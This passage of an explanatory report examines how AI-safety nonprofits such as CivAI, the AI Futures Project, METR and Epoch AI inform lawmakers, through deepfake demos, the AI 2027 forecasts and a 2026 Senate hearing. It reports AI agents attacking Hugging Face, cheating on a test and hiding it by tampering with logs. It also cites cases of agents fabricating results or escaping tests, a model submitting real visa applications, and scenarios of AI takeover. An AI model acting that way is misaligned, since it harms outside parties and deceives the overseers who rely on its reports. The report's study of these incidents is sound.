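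CivAI hadn't trained any models for this. Its other founder, Siddharth Hiregowdara, said they had only combined publicly available ones behind a simple interface. Krietzberg noticed that the pictures and the article stopped being convincing under a little scrutiny, though people scrolling through social media rarely look that closely.

CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* describes a milder demonstration that anyone can try, a website that turns a visitor's selfie into a deepfake in about five seconds. The site then explains how people use deepfakes for sexual abuse and how deepfakes weaken trust in real photographs, and it ends with a timeline of possible future risks. By default, it deletes the selfie and the deepfake immediately, according to CivAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024).

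Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists audiences for the fuller demonstrations, including staff at NIST, a group of state legislators studying AI regulation, police from the Washington area and AARP, which represents older Americans. In Sacramento in May 2025, CivAI cloned the face and voice of California assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who had volunteered. He called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, gave the demonstration himself to election officials from the state's 15 counties. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, used a similar approach at an exhibition in Congress in 2025.

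The founders think officials have heard the warnings many times without taking them in. Krietzberg's reaction supports this view. He had been writing about AI for months and learned nothing new, yet he came away worried that scammers might call his family using his voice. Moore told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." But these comments come from people who agreed to be quoted soon after a striking experience, and controlled experiments on risk messages are a better test of whether such effects last.

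*Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* explains that CivAI shows its cybersecurity demonstrations only to approved organisations, to prevent misuse. Criminals could find the same models themselves, but a finished tool that needs only a web address would save them much of the effort. CivAI has also briefed government bodies on biological risks, and a newer demonstration covers how AI could increase the threat of biological attacks. Secrecy is easier to defend there, because a public version might teach people how to carry out an attack. The drawback of private demonstrations is that outsiders can't find out how often the software failed in rehearsal, or whether a specialist would consider its output accurate.

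### What a demonstration proves

CivAI calls its demonstrations a new kind of evidence, "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible", because people can use them firsthand. This is right, within limits. Someone who has just heard a colleague's voice cloned from an old video can't reasonably still believe that voice cloning is impossible or requires an expert. That is useful information for officials whose understanding of AI is two years old.

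CivAI's demonstration provides much less evidence about how much harm to expect than about how quickly AI can write a personal scam email. Suppose a fraudster needs 20 minutes to research and write each message, and one recipient in ten falls for it. The fraudster could send three messages an hour and find 0.3 victims. At 30 seconds a message, the same fraudster could send 120 an hour and find 12 victims. The demonstration supports the 30-second figure, but not the one-in-ten success rate, because Krietzberg knew the email was coming. It also doesn't show how many messages a spam filter would stop. To find out, somebody would have to send such emails to people who weren't expecting them and compare the results with those of ordinary scams.

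Whether AI can produce election fakes is a separate question from how much effect they have. Hansen warned that a flood of posts in the style of trusted local newspapers could keep people away from the polls, and somebody had already used a fake call from President Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire. But the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* as conceding that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

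The gap is wider in biology. A model may answer a technical question correctly, but a novice might have found the same answer in a textbook, or might be unable to do the laboratory work no matter how much advice they got. A proper test would compare people who have the AI with people who have only ordinary reference material, using harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

CivAI can narrow the gap by repeating a demonstration and counting the results. CivAI's *Press* includes coverage of a January 2026 demo in which xAI's Grok models consistently preferred Elon Musk to Mahatma Gandhi. The consistency matters because a single odd answer would have proved very little.

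CivAI has also moved closer to campaigning. In May 2025 its founders said they didn't pitch particular policies to lawmakers. By August 2026 it was arguing in the Wall Street Journal for policies on powerful open-weight models, and in September it appeared on NBC to explain why regulation was urgent. Viewers can still trust what the software does on the screen, but the people who choose what to show have a view on the issue.

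### AI 2027

While CivAI can demonstrate only what already exists, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes what might come next. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but automate its programming by early 2027. OpenBrain uses them for AI research, each generation helps build a better one, and by the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A Chinese rival is close behind. The story has two endings. If the company races on, the AIs eventually kill humanity. If it slows down and rebuilds its systems, humans survive, but a small group of them holds enormous power.

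The story draws on research notes that estimate when AI will outperform human programmers and how much this would speed up further research. The estimates supply dates and growth rates, and the narrative fills in what companies and governments might do in the meantime. The plot had to use a single date, although the model gives a range. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that when they began writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event had an even chance of happening. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's version of the model gave December 2028 for superhuman coding, and he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. The year in the title was therefore a plausible early date rather than the authors' consensus.

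Lifland defends so much detail by arguing that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to work through. If a story had 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them came true would be about 12%. Repeatedly choosing the most likely next event also tends to make a story run too fast. If each of ten steps in a story had an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking six, a writer who always picked the more likely length would finish the story in ten months, but the average would be 20.

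The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) instead sets out five futures so that policymakers can look for measures that would work in all of them. This approach is probably more useful for drafting policy than a single dated storyline, but it is harder to check against events, because one of the five futures will usually look roughly right afterwards.

### How the predictions turned out

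Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) publicly graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, converting each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In August, the AI Futures Project added verdicts on the first half of 2026.

| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue runs at $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
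| Companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Personal-assistant agents appear in mid-2025 but few people use them | Correct |
| Coding automation in early 2026 | "Very on-point", in the authors' judgement |
| China pools its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months, on Epoch AI's index |
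| Leading company can keep out criminal gangs and rogue insiders | Probably not, since AI agents can still get past companies' security |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that, overall, the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%, but they thought these were worse guides. By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, had rated the predictions more favorably, with actual events only about a month behind, but acknowledged that the predictions for mid-2025 were the easiest to check.

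An error in AI 2027 makes its forecasts harder to assess. The published curve of future time horizons didn't match the model behind it. METR's 80% time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace projected by a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. AI 2027's authors acknowledged the error and now report both figures.

Second Thoughts raised a more important complaint. The scenario's authors estimated that the speed-up AI gives to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the plot depends on AI speeding up research, and a company can sell many subscriptions without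 that happening. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a better explanation. They had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the real starting point was further back than they had thought.

The forecasters also disagreed from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the research note on timelines, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected. In October 2025 it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work". Progress over the following months was closer to the faster forecasts, at least on ordinary programming.

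### A parameter worth 22 years

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated when this would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length an automated coder would need, which requires guessing both that length and the shape of the curve.

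The shape depends on a parameter that the group calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Let T be the time the next doubling of the horizon takes, and suppose that each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before. Then the time needed for n doublings is

T(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

for any g other than 1. If g is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If g is below 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and the total time can never exceed T/(1 − g), however many there are. The horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. That may sound absurd, but an AI that could do anything people can do would have no longest task, so the curve probably has to bend upwards eventually.

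Take a model with a five-hour horizon and suppose that automated coding requires about ten working years. That is 12 doublings. If the next one takes six months, the results are:

| g | Time to reach ten working years | Time for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.7 years | 19.9 months |
| 1.0 | 6.0 years | 18.0 months |
| 0.9 | 3.6 years | 16.3 months |
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 14.6 months |

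These numbers are invented, and the real model uses "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months, but they show the difficulty. After three doublings the four curves are only a few months apart, too close for METR's noisy measurements to separate, but by the end they are more than eight years apart. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there was little data to estimate it.

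The group largely agreed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the time-horizon method as having "huge weaknesses" and gave most weight to a different one. That method starts from coding uplift, u, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that u − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those guesses, u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

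This calculation is much less sensitive to its inputs. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the answer to about May 2029. Keeping 2 but shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, which is closer to what the employee surveys imply, gives November 2027. The gap between these dates is a year and a half, down from 22 years, but the method still assumes that a trend in people's impressions of their own productivity will continue.

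A third method, based on companies' revenue, gave a similar date, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same three people guessed the inputs for every method, and they admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his own numbers for it.

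### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later after it was published and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 in April, and in August he moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median moved from the early 2030s to January 2030, but his 80% range in August still ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so wide that almost no outcome could contradict it.

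Reporters found these changes hard to follow. In January Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in recent articles. The group's website had added to the confusion by using Lifland's later dates by default, although Kokotajlo was the better-known forecaster. It now uses Kokotajlo's. In August the group also clarified an ambiguity in its own forecasts, which now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. A government that slowed development would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong.

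The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's new estimates of how much research at Anthropic had sped up to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

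All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

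They reached the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in models' "research taste" (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. For another estimate, they took the AI Futures Model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's 1.7, and got a median of February 2027.

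That last method deserves the least trust because the model had just failed badly, and the authors said they could reach no strong conclusion about why. The remaining simulations correctly predicted the November result, but some may have done so for the wrong reasons, which would make them poor guides to 2027. Much of the evidence also comes from one company. If AI's share of the acceleration was the same everywhere, METR's lower estimate for all developers would put AI's contribution at only about 1.3. The authors said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that these would undermine the main conclusions.

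Still, the direction of the change seems right. Progress that the authors had thought very unlikely apparently happened, and Second Thoughts' complaint about slow research uplift is now much weaker.

### Plan A

By then the AI Futures Project was no longer only forecasting. In July 2026 it published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Alexander calls the scenario a wish list and a road map in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten.

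The scenario covers 2027 to 2040 and includes a system for verifying that both sides keep the deal, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that summarised it. The scenario also outlines alternatives in which the United States sabotages China's AI projects (Plan B), uses up some of its lead to work on safety (Plan C) or races at full speed (Plan D), or the world halts development indefinitely (Plan S). It gives Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening and Plan D the highest chance, at 25% to 50%.

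People who want faster AI development objected to the premise that superintelligence would otherwise destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people would get the benefits of AI only if they avoided the risks. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised, he again presented Plan A as a proposal.

A policy written as a story has to specify what each government does and in what order, so a diplomat or a chip engineer can find the step that wouldn't work. But the writers also decide how the Chinese government responds, so a treaty that holds in the story is no evidence that a real one would. They give Plan A low odds, which is a useful warning against treating the story as evidence.

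The November forecast created a problem for the plan's timetable. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, the two governments have far less time to negotiate than they would if superintelligence were due in 2030. The forecasters responded by calling for an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement. Readers have reason to check the modelling, because the same people produced the forecast and the recommendation, and a shorter forecast makes the recommendation look more urgent. But the forecasters' record doesn't suggest that they choose dates to suit their politics, since they moved their dates later in 2025 even though this weakened their case.

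### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. They don't claim to know when this would happen.

They start from the fact that engineers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding what the numbers do. Training rewards behaviour, so it doesn't determine what the system will want when it has options it never had in training. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought out sugary food, but whose descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence whose goals had drifted similarly would use resources that people need to live. People would lose the struggle,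 much as a beginner loses to a chess program without being able to say in advance which moves will beat them.

The book has its own scenario, in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control and destroys humanity. Unlike the plot of *AI 2027*, this story is not central to the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one illustration of an outcome they think could come about in many ways, so a flaw in the story doesn't refute their argument. They want an international ban on developing superintelligence, enforced by controlling the chips it would need. Plan A is milder, since it ends with governments allowing superintelligence after years of safety work.

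The weakest step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is from imperfect goals to fatal ones. An AI with somewhat mistaken values might still care enough about people to leave them alone, and developers might discover and correct the worst failures in weaker models first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correction that works on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to overpower its makers, and that nobody would get a second try. This is a good reason for caution, but it also makes their position very hard to test. If today's models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the dangerous ones haven't arrived yet. *AI 2027*, by contrast, included a benchmark score that critics could check within four months.

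## How the information reaches lawmakers

A CivAI demonstration or *AI 2027* may convince a legislator that something must be done, but a bill also needs definitions, thresholds and penalties. The nonprofits supply material for these by briefing legislators and their staff in private, testifying at hearings, advising government departments and publishing work that official reports cite. Some also campaign openly for particular laws.

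Nonprofits can brief lawmakers and campaign on the same day. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a one-hour private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Tegmark's institute, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed an open letter to the Senate's leaders dated that day. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. It cited the summer's incidents and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

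Consultations leave less of a public record. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists technical consultations for the European Union's AI Office in 2026 and for Britain's science and technology department in 2024 and 2025, but gives no details of the advice. Epoch AI prefers to publish its work, but makes exceptions when governments consult it on sensitive topics.

Claims of influence are therefore easy to make and hard to check. The evidence for them can be sorted into four grades, from weakest to strongest.

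| Grade | What would show it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Being cited | A reference in a report, bill or speech | Whether the writer had already decided |
| Being consulted | A witness list, contract or record of a meeting | Whether anyone acted on the advice |
| Wording being adopted | A suggested text that turns up in the next draft | Whether the draft became law, and whether others had suggested the same |
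| A decision going differently | Good evidence of what officials would otherwise have done | Little, but such evidence is rare |

### Chris Painter's testimony

On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The other witnesses were Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the subcommittee that held the hearing, and Andy Kim of New Jersey is its senior Democrat.

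The main example before the senators was the attack on Hugging Face in July, which METR had investigated at OpenAI's offices. Painter told them it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts he supplied. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them, or roughly 7%, attacked Hugging Face.

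Painter also explained that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. He said the attack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". This may matter more to a legislator than the numbers, because a law that punishes companies when their agents break into other people's computers wouldn't cover agents that deceive their own developer on its own machines.

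He mainly recommended more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR had already published more detailed requests, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. METR had collected 44 cases of agents from large AI companies working against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results. It wanted companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations, and could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Their scope would be much wider than the seven questions OpenAI had let METR answer in the summer.

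Other witnesses proposed stronger measures. Kokotajlo wanted Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs and how they divide computing power between safety research and other work. Hobbhahn asked for a law requiring "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders with an employee's level of access test models throughout their development. Ohm recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) when an agent causes death or serious physical injury.

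### What the senators did with it

In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley argues that makers of AI agents, like makers of any other product, should answer for the damage if they were reckless. The day before the hearing, he had announced that he would introduce a bill making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Painter's testimony can't have prompted that decision, although METR's August findings might have contributed to it.

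Even that is uncertain. Hawley had also opened an investigation of OpenAI, giving the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and he called its decision to continue testing reckless. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* traces the evidence for that charge to OpenAI's own account of the incident, which came out the same day as METR's.

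Hawley's partner on the liability bill was Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the two had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* a day later that they had only announced plans to introduce it.

Two senators addressed matters closer to Painter's recommendation. Kim worried that many incidents never become public, so policymakers don't know how large the problem is. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency and options for an incident-reporting law. Most of the other senators made arguments that the testimony neither supported nor undermined. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa warned against falling behind China, and Gary Peters of Michigan thought policymakers were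 caught between the two dangers. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue agents operate freely. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut urged support for an earlier bill of his and Hawley's that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, but a spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. Witnesses at a hearing get about five minutes for their opening statements, so OpenAI had far more access to lawmakers than its investigators did.

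In October, incident policy moved partly in the direction Painter had recommended. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. A day later, three agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

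Painter had asked for disclosure to the public, whereas this process brings the reports to federal officials. Its immediate cause was Anthropic's disclosure, not the hearing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had published its own voluntary framework for reporting incidents two weeks before Painter spoke. His testimony may have made incident reporting look like a more natural remedy, but the White House had enough other reasons to want it. The hearing is good evidence that senators consulted METR and used its facts, but there is no sign yet that any of them decided differently because of it.

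### Taking sides

Epoch AI has the strictest neutrality rules. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it will point out what a policy would do. CivAI takes no position on particular bills, but it has recently argued in public for policies on open-weight models. METR recommends certain kinds of policy, such as disclosure and outside investigation.

A group that takes no position on policy can work with people who disagree about it. Epoch AI has done projects for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as well as for governments. A campaigner and an industry lobbyist can both cite its count of the models above a threshold without seeming to endorse the other side. However, Epoch AI has no say in how they use the count. If a committee misreads one of its charts while drafting a bill, Epoch AI can correct the reading, but under its own rules it can't ask for a different bill.

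METR's position is more awkward, because the disclosure and independent investigations it recommends would also give METR more to work with. Its advice isn't wrong for that reason, and few people know better how little outsiders can see, but legislators have reason to ask for a second opinion. Some in Washington already distrust METR for other reasons, even though it declines to campaign. Curi reports that critics have singled out some of its people for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long worried about AI. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

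The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) set out openly to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4), the kind of nonprofit that may lobby freely. CAIP drafted a complete bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. Under the revised version of April 2025, private auditors would have to examine the most advanced models, and a small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if its audit was inadequate. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, argued that compulsory audits would give evaluators more leverage. A company that doesn't have to allow an audit can limit what the auditors see, a problem METR has described in its own work.

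In under two years, CAIP had 406 meetings with congressional offices, about four a week, with an average of around six full-time staff. It also held panels and happy hours for congressional staff. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to give interactive demonstrations of AI risks, and Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. Green-Lowe found that many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. They often wanted to know what other groups thought of a proposal, because most offices prefer to support bills with a chance of passing.

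Green-Lowe also claimed some results of the third grade. He said three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills. The edits would, for example, have given a safety office more power or kept its officials financially independent. He wouldn't name the offices because doing so would have breached Washington's norms, so outsiders can't compare the drafts. None of the three bills passed. In another case, Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, wrote to the heads of AI companies in language that partly echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. Anyone with both documents could check the similarity.

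These claims come from an appeal for money, so they should be read cautiously. The appeal failed, and the Center for AI Policy says it ran out of funds in 2025 and stopped most of its work, keeping only a network of young volunteers and a free, confidential service for reviewing draft bills.

Green-Lowe had predicted that the staffers he knew would ask for CAIP's advice if they took up strong legislation after a "warning shot". One came about a year after CAIP shut down. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed that independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department check the security of the most powerful models, according to a Reuters report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. CAIP had also proposed private auditors supervised by a government office, but other industries have used that arrangement for decades, so the similarity is weak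 evidence that anyone drew on CAIP's draft.

Because CAIP advocated openly, it could offer congressional offices finished bill text to edit and introduce, which Epoch AI can't do. Open advocacy also made CAIP dependent on donors who wanted to pay for lobbying and on a Congress that was passing very few laws of any kind.

### Who chose the compute thresholds?

Epoch AI may have influenced the compute thresholds in American and European law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on that December, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk," which brings extra duties, unless its developer can show otherwise.

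Understanding either threshold requires a rough idea of how much compute existing models used. The best public estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By that estimate, the European threshold covered GPT-4, while the American threshold was above every model then known. Epoch AI's founders had been publishing such estimates since early 2022, so the officials could have used them.

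But neither legal text credits Epoch AI or sets out a calculation. Officials could also have asked the companies or used another estimate of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI lists consultations for the EU's AI Office, but they date from 2026, more than two years after officials chose 10²⁵. The thresholds are also round powers of ten, which don't suggest that officials worked closely from any database. Epoch AI's data was probably part of the background knowledge of the people who chose the numbers. Supporting a stronger claim would require drafts or recollections from the officials.

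Epoch AI's role in interpreting the thresholds is much easier to see. In its published trend, the compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the tenfold difference between the two thresholds equals only about 17 months of growth. A threshold that covers a handful of models when a law passes may therefore soon cover dozens.

The same data can't show whether a particular secretive company has crossed a threshold. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ "speculative", and the margin of error runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, which includes both thresholds.

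In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that introduced the American threshold, but California used the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, to define a frontier model in SB 53, the AI safety law it passed later that year. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took fewer operations to train, so they fall outside California's definition, although the company would still be covered if even one of its other models exceeded the threshold. Public estimates of Claude's compute were too high, so legislators who relied on them could not easily have foreseen that most of these models would fall outside the definition.

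### METR's chart in an official report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses METR's time horizons in its summary of what AI can do. It tells policymakers that coding agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

Those figures match METR's horizons at an 80% success rate. The better-known 50% horizon of the strongest model METR had measured by then was about five hours. The report thus used the more cautious number, which suits readers who might otherwise expect too much of an agent. But "reliably" is a generous word for an 80% success rate. An official who read the report and a colleague who read a newspaper could also have seen figures that differed by a factor of ten without realising that both came from the same tests.

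The report makes no policy recommendations, so a citation there brings METR's work to officials' attention without tying it to any decision. The citation belongs in the first grade of evidence of influence, though a citation in an official summary for many governments is stronger evidence than most.

### The state laws

No state law names METR or Epoch AI as an evaluator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it lets developers choose those parties. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies mainly on developers' published safety plans and incident reports.

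SB 53's acknowledged source was a report by academics that Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, revised SB 53 to follow the report's recommendations. The bill's sponsors included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous inside a company before release, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. METR may have influenced this requirement, but other researchers were making the same argument in the months before the law passed.

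One of METR's ideas also reached lawmakers indirectly, through AI companies. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea that a company should commit in advance to the safeguards it will need before its models reach a given level of danger. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and thanked ARC Evals for its help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write similar policies. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

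This is probably the best-documented case of an idea of METR's ending up in a law. It still falls short of the fourth grade, because the leading companies already had these policies by 2025, and a legislature looking for something the industry could hardly refuse might have picked them no matter who thought of them first.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A nonprofit could in principle do this work, but METR's rule against taking AI companies' money would get in the way if the companies have to pay their auditors, as they do in finance. Cotra has also argued, speaking for herself, that the science isn't yet ready for audits of the risk of losing control of AI. California's legislature has passed another bill, SB 813, on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates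 OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Such laws create a market for evaluators, and accounting and security firms are at least as well placed as a nonprofit with a few dozen staff to serve it.

In Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and "partner with third-party experts like METR". They noted that the only people who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Under their proposal, METR would have the government's authority behind it, which might remove the need for a company's consent, but it would also be working for an institution that answers to politicians.

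### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill, described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. After that, such systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

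The nonprofits appear to have influenced the bill. The Future of Life Institute had called for a ban on superintelligence eleven months before the bill came out. Its president was due to brief senators at Sanders's invitation a week before the bill's release, alongside a METR researcher.

The order of events weakens the case. Sanders was already planning the bill when he arranged the briefing, as Semafor reported the week before, so the briefing can't have given him the idea. Since at least February, he had been speaking publicly about who would control AI. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Casar demanding compulsory independent testing on 22 July, right after OpenAI's disclosure and five weeks before METR published its findings. A week later, after reports that the model had hacked a second company,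 he called for a congressional hearing, according to Common Dreams.

Other people were also pressing Congress to act. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) linked lawmakers' alarm to his warning and the Hugging Face attack. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI was lobbying for a much milder national safety law. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill came amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced work.

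The text of the bill also doesn't show whether Sanders and Casar took the idea of a ban from the institute's 2025 letter. If they did, they changed it a good deal, because the letter set conditions for lifting the ban and they made theirs permanent. By then, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had also made the case for a ban to a wide audience.

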